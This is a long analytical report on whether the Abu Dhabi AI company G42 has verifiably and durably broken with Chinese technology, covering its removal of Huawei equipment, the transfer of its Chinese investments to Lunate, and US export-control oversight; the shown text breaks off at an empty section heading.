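# Whether G42's break from Chinese technology can be verified and will last

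## What G42 is and what it has promised

Group 42 Holding (G42) is an artificial intelligence company founded in 2018 and based in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its businesses build data centres, rent out computing power, analyse data for governments and run hospitals. Until late 2023 it bought equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and computing company that the US government treats as a security risk, and held shares in Chinese technology firms. It then announced that it was giving up both to keep its access to American technology. The US has since expanded its side of the bargain. In July 2026 it eased restrictions on exports of advanced chips to the UAE, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). G42's side is harder to establish, partly because its promises were narrower than the headlines suggested.

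### Ownership and management

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is the UAE's national security adviser, the Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president. He also oversees a set of state and private investment vehicles far larger than G42. Gordon (2023), in Fortune, described the company as under Tahnoon's control. Peng Xiao, the group chief executive, spent a decade at the American software firm MicroStrategy. He later gave up his US citizenship and became an Emirati citizen, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

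G42 names four investors on its website: Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds; Silver Lake, an American private equity firm; Microsoft; and the family office of the American hedge fund founder Ray Dalio. Silver Lake invested about $800 million in 2021 and Microsoft $1.5 billion in 2024. The website doesn't list the size of each investor's stake, and because G42 is a private company, there are no stock-exchange filings to check.

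G42's board mixes Emirati officials and American businessmen. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, Sheikh Tahnoon attended its last meeting of 2025 with Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Jassem Al Zaabi, another senior Abu Dhabi official. Xiao, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Egon Durban of Silver Lake and the American lawyer Martin Edelman also attended. Because Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman, is the country's national security adviser, a promise from G42 is close to a promise by the Emirati state. The Americans on the board can see more than outsiders can, but Microsoft and Silver Lake have invested in G42, and Edelman works for it.

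Four subsidiaries come up repeatedly in the dispute over China:

- Core42 sells cloud computing and AI infrastructure.
- Khazna builds and leases data centres, including ones for Microsoft. G42 held 60% of it and the Emirati telecoms group e& the rest, until e& announced in February 2025 that it would sell its share to G42, Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund for AI investments.
- Presight analyses data, largely for governments. It trades on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, and G42 kept 68.5% of it after a share sale in September 2025, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 sells 2% stake in Presight AI* (2025).
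- M42 is a health care group that G42 formed with Mubadala's health business.

### American chips, Chinese suppliers

Training and running large AI models takes thousands of specialised processors working together, and G42 wants a great many of the best ones, which American firms, above all Nvidia, design. G42 executives described to CSIS researchers three data centres under construction for Microsoft, with a combined 160 megawatts of power, enough for nearly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They also spoke of building 10 to 100 times the capacity in the Microsoft plan. The UAE government told the researchers that it aims to draw 20% of its non-oil economy from AI by 2031. CSIS argued that Chinese suppliers could not meet demand on that scale because US export controls limit both the quality and the number of AI chips China can make. G42 has tried to spread its purchases among several chip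 firms, and it is an investor in Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI processors, and one of its largest customers. But Cerebras is also subject to US export controls.

G42 had several kinds of ties to Chinese companies. Huawei supplied it with servers and other data-centre equipment (Confino, 2023, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*). G42 also worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI, and much of its other work with Chinese firms was AI research. Its investment arm, 42XFund, held about $100 million of shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and G42 also had stakes in the phone maker Honor and the server maker xFusion, both former Huawei businesses. According to EnterpriseAM, G42 launched the fund in 2022 with $10 billion, gave it a headquarters in Shanghai and put a former investment chief of the Chinese retailer JD.com in charge of the office there.

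### The pledges, in order

The first pledge came on 7 December 2023, ten days after the New York Times had reported American fears that China was using G42 for espionage and to obtain advanced technology and Americans' genetic data. Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 had to choose: "We cannot work with both sides." His actual commitment was more modest than that widely reported quote. In Confino's account, G42 would phase out hardware *purchases* from Huawei and wind down its dealings with Chinese partners that might pose security risks. Al-Monitor understood the same interview to mean that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware altogether. The difference matters because a company can stop buying servers but keep using its existing ones for years. Xiao was also vague about the Chinese partners, saying "we simply cannot do much more" with them. Neither account mentions a deadline or an outside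 inspector.

Four weeks later, on 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking her to consider trade restrictions on G42. He alleged that the company had extensive links to China's military and intelligence services. G42 denied the allegations, as The National (2024) reported on 12 January. The company also made a new claim about timing, writing in its *Statement on the New York Times article* that it had pursued "a commercial strategy since 2022 to fully align with our U.S. partners" and had avoided engaging with Chinese companies.

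That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. In 2022 G42 was setting up a $10 billion fund in Shanghai, and in December 2023 Xiao was still talking about phasing out purchases from Huawei and about having to make a choice. But the statement applies only "in the field of advanced technologies", which G42 did not define, and it describes a strategy, which G42 may not have finished carrying out. A senior G42 representative later described the ByteDance, Honor and xFusion stakes to CSIS as passive investments, so the company may never have counted them as "engaging". The 2022 claim could be true if read this narrowly, but an outsider could then learn very little from it.

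The second pledge, in February 2024, concerned investments. Bumfrey (2024), in *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*, reposted a Financial Times story in which 42XFund announced that it had "divested from all its investments in China". The fund would not discuss individual deals or say how much it had held. Xiao then repeated the claim on the record on 12 February, in Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024): "All of our China investments that were previously made are already divested". He added that G42 therefore no longer needed a physical presence in China.

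This statement is much firmer than the December one because it covers everything and describes a completed act. It still does not name the buyers of the stakes, and it contains no commitment about the future beyond Xiao's remark that G42 would now invest in the United States and other Western markets. In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024), Gallagher responded carefully, saying he was glad to see G42 "reduce its investment exposure" to Chinese companies.

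Even the date of the sale is uncertain. The representative who spoke to CSIS said it took place in November 2023. If so, G42 sold the shares before Xiao's first interview and apparently didn't announce the sale for about three months. In December, Confino still listed the ByteDance shares among G42's holdings.

In both interviews Xiao spoke for G42. He made no promise on behalf of Sheikh Tahnoon's other companies, or of the UAE.

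### How US export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods and technologies may go to which countries and buyers. To export a sensitive item such as an advanced AI chip, a company may need a licence, which is government permission for that particular export. The licence depends heavily on the end user, the organisation that will use the item, and BIS can attach conditions to it. G42 documents seen by CSIS list some of these conditions: inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring and a duty to tell BIS about breaches. The rules still apply after the goods leave the United States, so the owner of an American chip in Abu Dhabi may need fresh permission to send it to a third country.

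Countries fall into groups, some with easier export terms than others. In late 2024 the UAE shared a group with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen, and one Emirati official complained to CSIS about being grouped with "our crazy neighbors". Individual organisations can get easier or harsher terms than their country. The harshest treatment short of a ban is a place on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations, including Huawei, to which exports need a licence that BIS often refuses. Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to examine whether G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates, including Presight, belonged on the list. BIS instead eased the terms for G42, which since July 2026 has been on a list of UAE organisations that may receive certain advanced chips without an individual licence.

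These rules exist mainly to prevent diversion, in which controlled goods or technology reach a person or place the rules do not allow. Diversion can happen without smuggling. Gallagher worried that American hardware and software sold to G42 could pass to the company's own affiliates in China. Chips are also harder to control than most goods because customers can use them over a network without possessing them. This is called remote access, and it is the ordinary business of any cloud provider. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in Abu Dhabi gets much of the benefit of owning them, but nothing crosses a border for customs officers to inspect. Gallagher also warned that Huawei might obtain advanced cloud computing through partners such as G42.

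### Four kinds of break

People who say that G42 has "broken with China" may mean quite different things, and the evidence for each is different.

The most tangible part of G42's break from Chinese technology is equipment. Servers carry serial numbers and sit in known buildings, so an inspector can look for them, and removing them ought to produce invoices and scrap records. In June 2024, the White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed the Microsoft deal because it had pushed out Huawei as a supplier (Fortune, 2024). But a tour of one data centre shows only what is in that building on that day, and G42 has many buildings.

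Ownership is recorded in share registers, sale contracts, and the accounts of buyer and seller. But the register may not name the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls or profits from the asset. Divestment only means giving up an investment by sale or transfer, so Xiao's February statement would be accurate even if every share had gone to another company under the same chairman.

Know-how is much harder to trace. Software, research results and engineering advice can pass from one firm to another in a file or a conversation, and the original stays where it was. Any evidence tends to be in private correspondence or in intelligence reports that the public cannot read. In his letter, Gallagher urged BIS to investigate whether G42 and Xiao were using ties with Carnegie Mellon University, the American AI firm Petuum and an Abu Dhabi AI university to pass on technology illicitly.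 The links he listed were shared posts, joint research and past investors, which show an opportunity to transfer technology but don't show that anyone did. A break can also only prevent future transfers, because nobody can take back what a former partner has already learned.

The last kind concerns access to computers, meaning who is logged in to G42's chips and what they are running. The data centre's operator holds the evidence, which consists of customer records and usage logs. An outsider can check it only if the operator shares those records or lets someone else install the monitoring. Even an accurate log may name a customer without revealing that it has a Chinese parent company.

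G42's two pledges look incomplete against this list. The December pledge was mostly about equipment and the February one about ownership. Xiao's only commitment on know-how was the general winding-down of Chinese partnerships, and neither statement covered remote access. Yet much of Gallagher's letter was about diversion, cloud access and the leakage of research. Removing Huawei servers addresses one real American fear, that Chinese spies could get in through Chinese equipment inside a data centre, but it doesn't affect who rents the Nvidia chips that replace them.

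Documents and inspections can in principle settle whether G42 has broken with Chinese technology, but they can't establish whether the break will last. That depends on what G42 and its chairman stand to gain or lose later, since a company that has scrapped every Huawei server can order new ones. Xiao gave a commercial reason for dropping Chinese AI partners, saying they were "not leaders in this domain", and Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that the American lead was the key reason they were willing to separate from China in AI. That reason is probably sincere, but it lasts only as long as the lead does. One official also said that Washington's requirements changed so often that real cooperation was close to impossible, and that the Emirati government was reluctant to cut more Chinese ties until it knew what it would get in return.

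## The removal of Huawei equipment from G42's data centres

G42 probably did remove a large amount of Huawei equipment. Microsoft officials say their staff watched some of the removal, and G42 had strong commercial reasons to carry it out. But nobody has published a list of what Huawei supplied, the date the last of it was removed or an independent audit, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 removed all of the equipment or only most of it.

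### What Huawei supplied

Public accounts of the equipment get little more specific than Confino's description, "servers and other equipment used in data centers". Tom's Hardware's *Company under CIA investigation for possibly allowing China access to U.S.-designed supercomputer* added in December 2023 that G42 was running its AI services on devices based on chips from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm. If so, G42 relied on Huawei machines for some of its core work and couldn't remove them until it had moved that work elsewhere. Tom's Hardware said G42 could in theory move it to new Cerebras machines, but that it was uncertain whether this was technically and economically feasible. It also quoted Nikki Sun of Chatham House, a London think tank, who thought it "very unlikely" that G42 could cut its Chinese connections entirely.

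The only public figure for the scale of the removal comes from a G42 representative, who told CSIS that the company was scrapping Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, more than Microsoft invested. The figure covers all Chinese suppliers, and nobody has said how much of it was Huawei's. A G42 representative also admitted that a sizable portion of the equipment had lost much of its value by the time G42 removed it. The figure therefore looks closer to what G42 originally paid than to the value it gave up. G42 would have had to replace many of those servers soon anyway, which makes the removal easier to believe but a weaker sign of commitment.

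### From phasing out to stripping out

In December 2023 Xiao promised only to phase out purchases from Huawei, but by the following April G42 was describing a broader change. *G42 Made Secret Pact with US to Divest from China* (Bartenstein, Hawkins et al., 2024) reported that BIS officials told the company in the summer of 2023 to choose between the US and China, and that the two sides then reached an understanding. G42 would reduce its presence in China and keep its access to American AI technology, including Nvidia's chips, or face possible punishment. A person familiar with the talks said the deal was costly for G42 because it had to remove "some Chinese technology" from its systems. G42's spokesman denied that US officials had threatened sanctions, but agreed that working with Microsoft and OpenAI required a move away from Chinese equipment and said "we are in the process of making that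 transition in a verifiable way."

The spokesman's remark shows that G42 had not finished the removal in April 2024. It was also an early public promise that somebody would be able to check, although he didn't say who or how. Neither side has published the understanding with BIS, so outsiders don't know whether it covered all Huawei equipment or only the "some" that the anonymous source mentioned. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, discussed G42's progress on a visit to the UAE in March 2024, according to Bartenstein and colleagues, but her department published no findings.

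Later accounts omit this uncertainty. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) places the removal before Microsoft's investment in April 2024 and treats that order of events as public record. This is hard to reconcile with G42's own statement, made the week of the investment, that the work was still going on.

### What American officials and Microsoft have said

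The White House comment that commentators most often cite is a statement of policy, and it is weaker than the headlines about it. According to Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*, Tarun Chhabra said that G42 had been working very closely with Huawei and that "we have an interest in changing that picture". He then called "the effort to work with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei" a positive development. Chhabra may well have known that the servers were gone, but in these quotations he didn't say so, and he gave no number or date. Press coverage went further: in June 2024, Fast Company Middle East's *White House praises $1.5 billion Microsoft-G42 deal for cutting Huawei ties* carried a Reuters report that the deal had forced G42 to sever its ties to Huawei. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*, used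 similar language.

In February 2026, a congresswoman asked Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, about G42's earlier ties to China, and he said that "to the best of his knowledge" they had been severed. MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), a repost of an article from the business news site AGBI, also quotes him as saying that the US had done "very thorough due diligence" and that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps". Helberg can see intelligence and licensing files that the public can't, so his answer is some evidence that the ties were cut. But he hedged it, spoke only of ties in general and didn't mention hardware, and the State Department hasn't released the due diligence.

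The best evidence comes from Microsoft, whose officials told CSIS that its staff had visited G42 facilities and seen workers removing and discarding Huawei equipment. Microsoft's staff could recognise a Huawei server, and the company would be embarrassed if the claim were false. But Microsoft also had a stake in G42 and wanted licences to ship chips to the UAE. The public has the account only second-hand, from unnamed officials who gave no sites or dates, so outsiders cannot tell how many buildings they meant.

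The CSIS researchers toured one site, a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. They were very unlikely to find old Huawei machines there. They wrote that they couldn't fully verify G42's claims about its wider security controls, and they disclosed that the Emirati government had paid some of the delegation's travel costs.

They also thought it odd that China hadn't publicly complained, since Beijing has retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment. They suggested that the two governments might have a quiet agreement. China's silence seems like weak evidence either way, because it could have kept quiet because the servers were old or because it sells the UAE many other things.

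### The "Western-only" account

*How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (Albergotti, 2024), a September article on the news site Semafor, reported a much stronger claim. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that G42's new data centres used "hardware made exclusively by Western nations", so that no Chinese supplier could have left a hidden way in. The article added that G42 had removed any part with ties to China from its older sites, even parts that were unplugged. G42 declined to comment.

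A year later, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) no longer distinguished between new and old sites. It described G42's data centres in the UAE as built from the ground up with Western hardware, which can't be true of a building that once held Huawei servers. The article cited Semafor's own earlier reporting for the hardware claim, and the company's side came from a G42 spokesperson, who talked about preventing the diversion of American chips. Neither article attributes the hardware claim to an inspector or government official. G42 and its contractors are most likely to know what is in the racks, so the claim very probably rests on the company's own word.

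"Western-made" is also imprecise. Factories in Taiwan produce most of Nvidia's chips, and an American-branded server may contain fans, cables and power supplies from China. The phrase presumably refers to the equipment's brand, but an inspector would need a more exact definition.

Albergotti also reported that G42 had hired contractors who work for the US Department of Defense to attack its defences and look for weaknesses. This test is useful, but it doesn't show what equipment is installed. A data centre could pass with a disused Huawei switch still in a cupboard. Microsoft's right to audit G42, which TNW mentions, concerns how G42 uses the technology. Neither company has published a hardware audit.

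### What proof would require

A convincing check would start with a complete list of sites, including rented space, and a list of every device at each site with its maker, model and serial number. The inspector would compare the device list with purchase, warranty and maintenance records from before the removal. Without those records, an inspector can confirm that a room contains no Huawei servers today but can't tell how many it used to contain or where they went.

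Disposal records would show what happened to the Huawei equipment after it left G42's data centres. A recycler's certificate listing serial numbers would show that those particular machines had been destroyed. Without such records, it is possible that G42 sold the machines or moved them to another company's building, and the Microsoft staff who saw equipment leaving might not have been able to tell.

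Labels can also mislead, since a search for "Huawei" would miss servers from xFusion, the former Huawei business in which G42 once held shares. A strict inspector would therefore open some machines and compare their firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its parts, with a clean copy from the manufacturer. The inspector would be checking whether each device is what its label claims and whether anybody has altered it.

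A data centre's cameras, door locks, cooling controls and network switches are also computers, and an intruder who gets into one may be able to reach the servers. According to Albergotti, G42 keeps its computing systems physically separate from the cameras and the cooling for this reason. Separation reduces the danger from an untrustworthy camera but doesn't show who made the camera.

G42 may soon have much of the information needed to verify the removal in one place. Varghese's *Presight, Khazna to build AI system to manage UAE's largest data centre* reports that the two G42 subsidiaries have signed a memorandum to manage energy, cooling, equipment performance and security at all 30 Khazna sites from a command centre in Abu Dhabi. Such a system would need a detailed register of equipment, which an inspector could ask for.

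### The data centres that came from e&

The list of sites is hard to draw up because Khazna has grown by merger. G42 and the telecoms group e& combined their data centres under Khazna, which was operating twelve by June 2022, according to a press release on Zawya. CSIS put the number at 24 in late 2024. A few months later, Khazna claimed 30 operational facilities, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UAE telco e& to sell its stake in Khazna Data Centers*.

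The public statements do not establish whether the removal covered the buildings that e& had contributed. The G42 representative who spoke to CSIS referred to the company's "facilities", and Semafor's sources referred to "older data centers". Either phrase could include or exclude the former e& sites.

Even if G42 counted those buildings, it may not own the machines inside them. Khazna mostly provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants can bring their own machines. Equinix, an American data-centre company, leases space in Khazna's sites in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, according to S&P Global (2025). e& is also a tenant, and remained a major customer after selling its stake in Khazna, according to MEED's *UAE telco sells $2.2bn Khazna Data Centre stake*.

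This matters because e& has not broken with Huawei. In February 2024, two months after Xiao's interview and while it still owned its share of Khazna, e& signed a memorandum with Huawei on cutting the carbon emissions of its infrastructure. CSIS found that the text expressly included data centres. The memorandum does not show that any Khazna building contains Huawei equipment. But e& could keep Huawei servers in rented space, and G42 could still truthfully say that it had removed its own Huawei equipment.

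Traffic from a data centre with no Chinese hardware might still cross Huawei equipment in the national phone network. Khazna Data Centers' *Khazna welcomes MGX and Silver Lake as strategic minority investors* (2025) described the telecoms operator e& as a continuing partner in providing "AI-grade connectivity". Encryption protects the traffic's content, but anyone claiming that Huawei equipment has been removed from the "data centres" needs to specify whether that includes the network connections.

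### A hypothetical inspection

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose G42 gave an inspector a list of 5,000 devices, 25 of which were still Huawei's, and the inspector picked 300 at random and examined each one properly.

Each device has a 6% chance of being sampled, so each Huawei device has a 94% chance of being missed. The chance that all 25 are missed is about 0.94^25, or 21%, so the inspector has about a 79% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, the inspector would have to examine roughly 560 devices.

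The fewer Huawei devices remain, the less likely an inspector is to find one. If only five were left, an inspector who sampled 300 devices would find one about 27% of the time. An inspector who sampled 300 and found none could be about 95% confident that fewer than 50 remained on the list. That would be good evidence of a large-scale removal, but it wouldn't show that every part had gone.

These percentages assume that the inspector chooses the devices and that the list is complete. If G42 chose them, or had time to remove or hide Huawei equipment first, the percentages would be meaningless. If the list omitted a building with 400 Huawei servers, the inspector would find none of those servers even after examining all 5,000 listed devices. To find the missing building, someone would have to compare the list with electricity bills, leases and old delivery records. In G42's case, a full list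 of sites is probably more useful than a larger sample.

### How the United States removed Huawei from its own networks

Washington spent years pressing its allies to remove Huawei equipment from their telecoms networks, as Lim noted. It also had to get the equipment out of networks at home, where many small rural carriers had bought from Huawei because it was cheap. Congress passed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act in March 2020, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, set up a programme to reimburse the carriers for replacing their equipment.

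The programme produces much of the paperwork that is missing in Abu Dhabi. Carriers had to itemise their equipment and estimate the cost of replacing it before they received any money. Each had a year from its first payment to finish the replacement. Carriers must send the FCC a status update every 90 days, which the FCC publishes. The FCC also reports regularly to Congress. Carriers must destroy the old equipment so that nobody can use it again, and keep documents proving that they did. The Act requires the FCC to conduct audits and random field inspections.

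Even so, the work ran late. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, but in 2022 the FCC approved costs of about $4.98 billion, so it could offer carriers only around 40% of that. Many asked for extensions, which the FCC can grant six months at a time. Congress didn't authorise the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024, nearly five years after it passed the Act.

If Semafor's sources were right, G42 had cleared its older data centres within about nine months of Xiao's first pledge. That is fast but plausible, because G42 had plenty of money and its servers stood in a few dozen buildings, whereas the American carriers had to send crews to remote towers across the country. More importantly, anyone can look up how far behind an American carrier is. G42 paid for its own removal, so no public body could withhold payment until it had seen the records, as the FCC did with the carriers.

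BIS has similar leverage through the conditions it attaches to export licences. When the Commerce Department approved a large shipment of Nvidia chips for G42 in November 2025, it said approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish these requirements, mainly so that companies would know what to expect. Publication would also show whether G42 has to report what hardware is in its buildings, or only what happens to the American chips.

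## The sale of Chinese investments and their transfer to Lunate

G42 probably gave up control of its Chinese shareholdings, but the only one that outsiders can trace did not go to an outside buyer. Seven months after G42 declared the sales complete, the same Abu Dhabi fund still held the entire stake, though control of the fund had passed to Lunate, an asset manager in Sheikh Tahnoon's business network. The other stakes probably also came under Lunate's control or have left no public trace.

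### The fund and its $10 billion

G42 launched the fund in August 2022, according to Reuters' *Mubadala-backed AI firm G42 sets up $10bn tech fund* (2022). It was first called the G42 Expansion Fund and later 42XFund. A G42 subsidiary ran it in partnership with the Abu Dhabi Growth Fund, which the state-controlled investment company ADQ had set up a year earlier, according to Communicate's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm Sets Up $10 Billion Fund for Tech Deals*. Xiao chaired its investment committee. Khalifa Al Suwaidi, who then ran the Abu Dhabi Growth Fund, was also a member, according to Trends MENA's *G42 launches $10bn technology growth fund*.

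G42's *42X Fund*, a page on the company's website, describes the $10 billion as a "capital commitment", a promise of money that investors normally pay in stages as a fund finds things to buy. Nobody has published how much the fund spent, in China or anywhere else. Its two Chinese purchases with known prices total about $200 million, or 2% of the $10 billion. Gulf Business reported that the fund also had "additional financial backers", but didn't name them.

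One of those purchases was the ByteDance stake. 42XFund bought it from existing shareholders in late 2022 or early 2023, at a price that valued ByteDance at $220 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023). At that valuation, $100 million buys about 0.05% of the company. A shareholder that small has practically no say in how ByteDance is run, so G42's later description of the investment as passive is believable.

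### Who owns and runs Lunate

Lunate launched in 2023 with $50 billion under management and called itself independent. GCC Business News' *Abu Dhabi’s Chimera launches alternative investment firm ‘Lunate’* named Chimera Investment and Lunate's senior managers as its owners. Chimera is part of Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire, according to Private Equity Wire's *Chimera-backed Lunate launches with $50bn in AUM*. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42’s China Fund* (2024) instead described Lunate as a unit of International Holding Company (IHC), a listed conglomerate that the sheikh chairs. Royal Group, his private investment firm and the parent of G42, owns most of IHC. Both accounts connect Lunate to Sheikh Tahnoon, though they differ on which company is directly above it.

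The managers overlap too, since Al Suwaidi sat on 42XFund's investment committee before becoming one of Lunate's three managing partners. The other two came from ADQ and Chimera, according to The Circuit's *Lunate’s $105 billion in assets make it an overnight MENA powerhouse*. In January 2026 Lunate appointed Mohamed Alsuwaidi, the UAE's investment minister, as chairman. He had run ADQ for seven years (The National, *Abu Dhabi’s Lunate appoints former chief executive of ADQ as chairman*, 2026).

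### The shares that stayed where they were

In July 2024, five months after the divestment announcement, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Lunate had taken over management of 42XFund and planned to hire a small team for it. They said the fund held stakes in "units" of Chinese companies, including ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Bloomberg didn't report a price. G42's spokesman referred questions to the fund, which didn't answer, and Lunate declined to comment.

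The JD.com part of this account can be checked because JD.com's industrial supplies business, Jingdong Industrials, applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, where applicants have to disclose their shareholders. Its *Application Proof*, the draft prospectus from September 2024, lists a UAE company called Expansion Project Technologies Holding SPV RSC Ltd. That company paid $100 million for 38,644,356 shares in March 2023 and still held the same number, or 1.57% of the business, at the time of the draft. It was wholly owned by a partnership, Expansion Fund I LP. The partnership's general partner, the firm that makes its decisions, was "ultimately owned by Lunate Holding RSC Ltd".

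Expansion Fund I is almost certainly 42XFund, or a large part of it. ADGM's *Expansion Fund I LP*, an entry in the public register of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone, lists G42 Asset Management as the fund's manager and 23 August 2022 as its founding date, days after G42 announced its Expansion Fund. The entry also marks the fund as withdrawn on 14 November 2023. The fund can't have closed then, since it still owned the Jingdong shares ten months later. The date probably marks when G42 stopped managing it.

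According to the G42 representative who spoke to CSIS, the company sold its Chinese shares in that same month. The "sale" may therefore have been the handover of the fund, with the shares still inside it. If so, Xiao's claim was still accurate for G42 itself. But the fund's claim to have given up all its Chinese investments looks wrong about Jingdong Industrials, unless whoever spoke for 42XFund meant G42's investment team and not the partnership that owned the shares.

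### Three grades of divestment

"Divested" can describe three quite different transactions:

- In a sale to an unrelated buyer, the seller gets a market price and loses both control and any future profit. Reversing it means finding the buyer and paying again.
- In a transfer to a company under common control, the seller's accounts no longer include the asset, but the same beneficial owner keeps it. Two sister companies can reverse the deal whenever their owner wants.
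- In a change of manager only, the investors who put up the money still own the asset through the fund, and a different firm decides when to buy and sell.

Which of the last two applies depends on who the fund's limited partners are. These investors supply most of the money and take most of the profit. If G42 was a limited partner and remained one, it gave up management of the fund but kept its investment. If it sold its interest to Lunate or another of the sheikh's companies, the sale was a transfer under common control. The Hong Kong filing doesn't name the limited partners.

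| Asset | Public evidence | Grade it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jingdong Industrials, bought for $100 million | Hong Kong filing with the same holding company and number of shares, and a general partner that Lunate owns | Change of manager at least, perhaps a transfer under common control |
| ByteDance, about $100 million | Unnamed sources: sold (Financial Times), or in the fund that Lunate took over (Bloomberg) | Probably the same as Jingdong, on weaker evidence |
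| Honor and xFusion, size unknown | G42's word that it no longer has Chinese investments | None; untraced |
| Anything in the fund's other holding companies | Registration records only | None; untraced |

The ByteDance row is partly guesswork. The Financial Times story that Bumfrey reposted relied on two people who said the sell-off included ByteDance, and they may have known of a real buyer. But five months later, Bloomberg's sources said the fund held a ByteDance stake, and the Hong Kong filing shows those sources were right about JD.com.

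The last row may be empty. LEI Registrar's *EXPANSION PROJECT TECHNOLOGIES HOLDING 4 SPV RSC LTD* shows that a company with nearly the same name as the Jingdong shareholder dates from April 2023 and was still active in April 2026. The "4" in its name suggests there were others. These companies could hold Honor or xFusion shares, investments outside China, or nothing.

### What Lunate has done with the assets

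Lunate hasn't said what it did with the Chinese portfolio. Jingdong Industrials finally listed in December 2025 at HK$14.10 a share, according to Bloomberg's *Jingdong Industrials Is Said to Raise $383 Million in HK IPO* (2025). If the fund still held all its shares in the company, they were worth about $70 million at that price, 30% less than it had paid.

The Lunate-run fund may not have held its Jingdong Industrials shares by the time of the later prospectus. Yicai Global's *JD.Com's Supply Chain Unit Jingdong Industrials Clears Hong Kong IPO Hearing* named the Abu Dhabi government and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, among the shareholders in that prospectus. The government's stake is presumably what Mubadala bought in the same funding round. The Authority may have bought the Lunate-run fund's shares, may have been an investor in that fund all along, or may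 have a separate holding. Yicai's summary doesn't show which of these is true, and it may have left Lunate out.

Lunate could sell or keep two stakes that cost about $100 million each without telling the press, because they are small compared with the rest of its business. It raised about $17 billion in 2024 and had invested some $13.5 billion of it by early 2025, The Circuit's *The Daily Circuit* reported. By December 2026 it was seeking at least $23 billion more, according to EconoTimes' *Lunate Exceeds 90% of Target for Abu Dhabi Fund* (2026).

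### Concealment or compliance

*American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee that is mainly about the Trump family's dealings with the UAE, says reporting suggests G42 "attempted to obfuscate its ties to Beijing" by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. Its only source for this is a July 2024 Bloomberg story, which said the move raised questions about the spirit of G42's understanding with Washington but offered no evidence about motive. The claim about motive is the staff's interpretation. Still, G42 let the public believe for five months that it had made an ordinary sale.

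In G42's defense, it no longer holds the assets itself, which may be all it promised. Bloomberg's sources didn't know exactly what it had agreed to do with them. The transfer could also have served a real security purpose. When G42 launched the fund, Xiao offered the companies it invested in "unique access to our networks, management, and operational assets". Offering that to Chinese technology firms is worrying if an AI company also wants Nvidia's chips. Lunate manages money, so having it run the investments could end that kind of access even if the profits still reach the same owner.

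But Gallagher's objection applies whether G42 or Lunate controls the shares. When he welcomed the news in February 2024, he argued that any investment in China funds the Communist Party's military build-up and surveillance, according to Export Compliance Daily. The transfer also would not reduce any influence that Beijing gains from Sheikh Tahnoon's financial interests in China.

G42 may well have technically kept its promise, but "divested" was a misleading word for what happened to the Jingdong shares. The US government may not have been misled, since BIS officials could have asked who was taking over the fund, and G42 may have told them.

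### Which records outsiders can inspect

Abu Dhabi Global Market's public fund register is the source of the November 2023 date. Each entry lists a fund's manager and legal form, but not its investors, holdings or prices. The holding companies are restricted scope companies (the "RSC" in their names), which have to disclose very little to the public, and the UAE keeps its registers of beneficial owners closed. IHC publishes more because it is listed, but its filings also need to be read with care. In one, IHC stated that it had acquired a controlling stake in G42, but a spokesperson later told Bloomberg that the deal hadn't gone through.

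China's company register names the shareholders of many mainland firms, so outsiders could check it for the Honor and xFusion stakes, though it may list only a holding company and not the person behind it. ByteDance's parent and Jingdong Industrials are both Cayman Islands companies, and the Cayman Islands don't open shareholder lists to the public. Hong Kong's listing process revealed the Jingdong stake, but once a company is trading, generally only investors with 5% or more have to report their holdings, so the fund could sell its 1.57% on the exchange without outsiders noticing.

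The most useful document would be a list of Expansion Fund I's limited partners before and after 14 November 2023, with a record of any payment to G42. It would show whether G42 sold its interest, to whom and at what price. The fund's manager must have such a list, and BIS could ask for it when G42 next needs a licence.

### MGX and the American TikTok business

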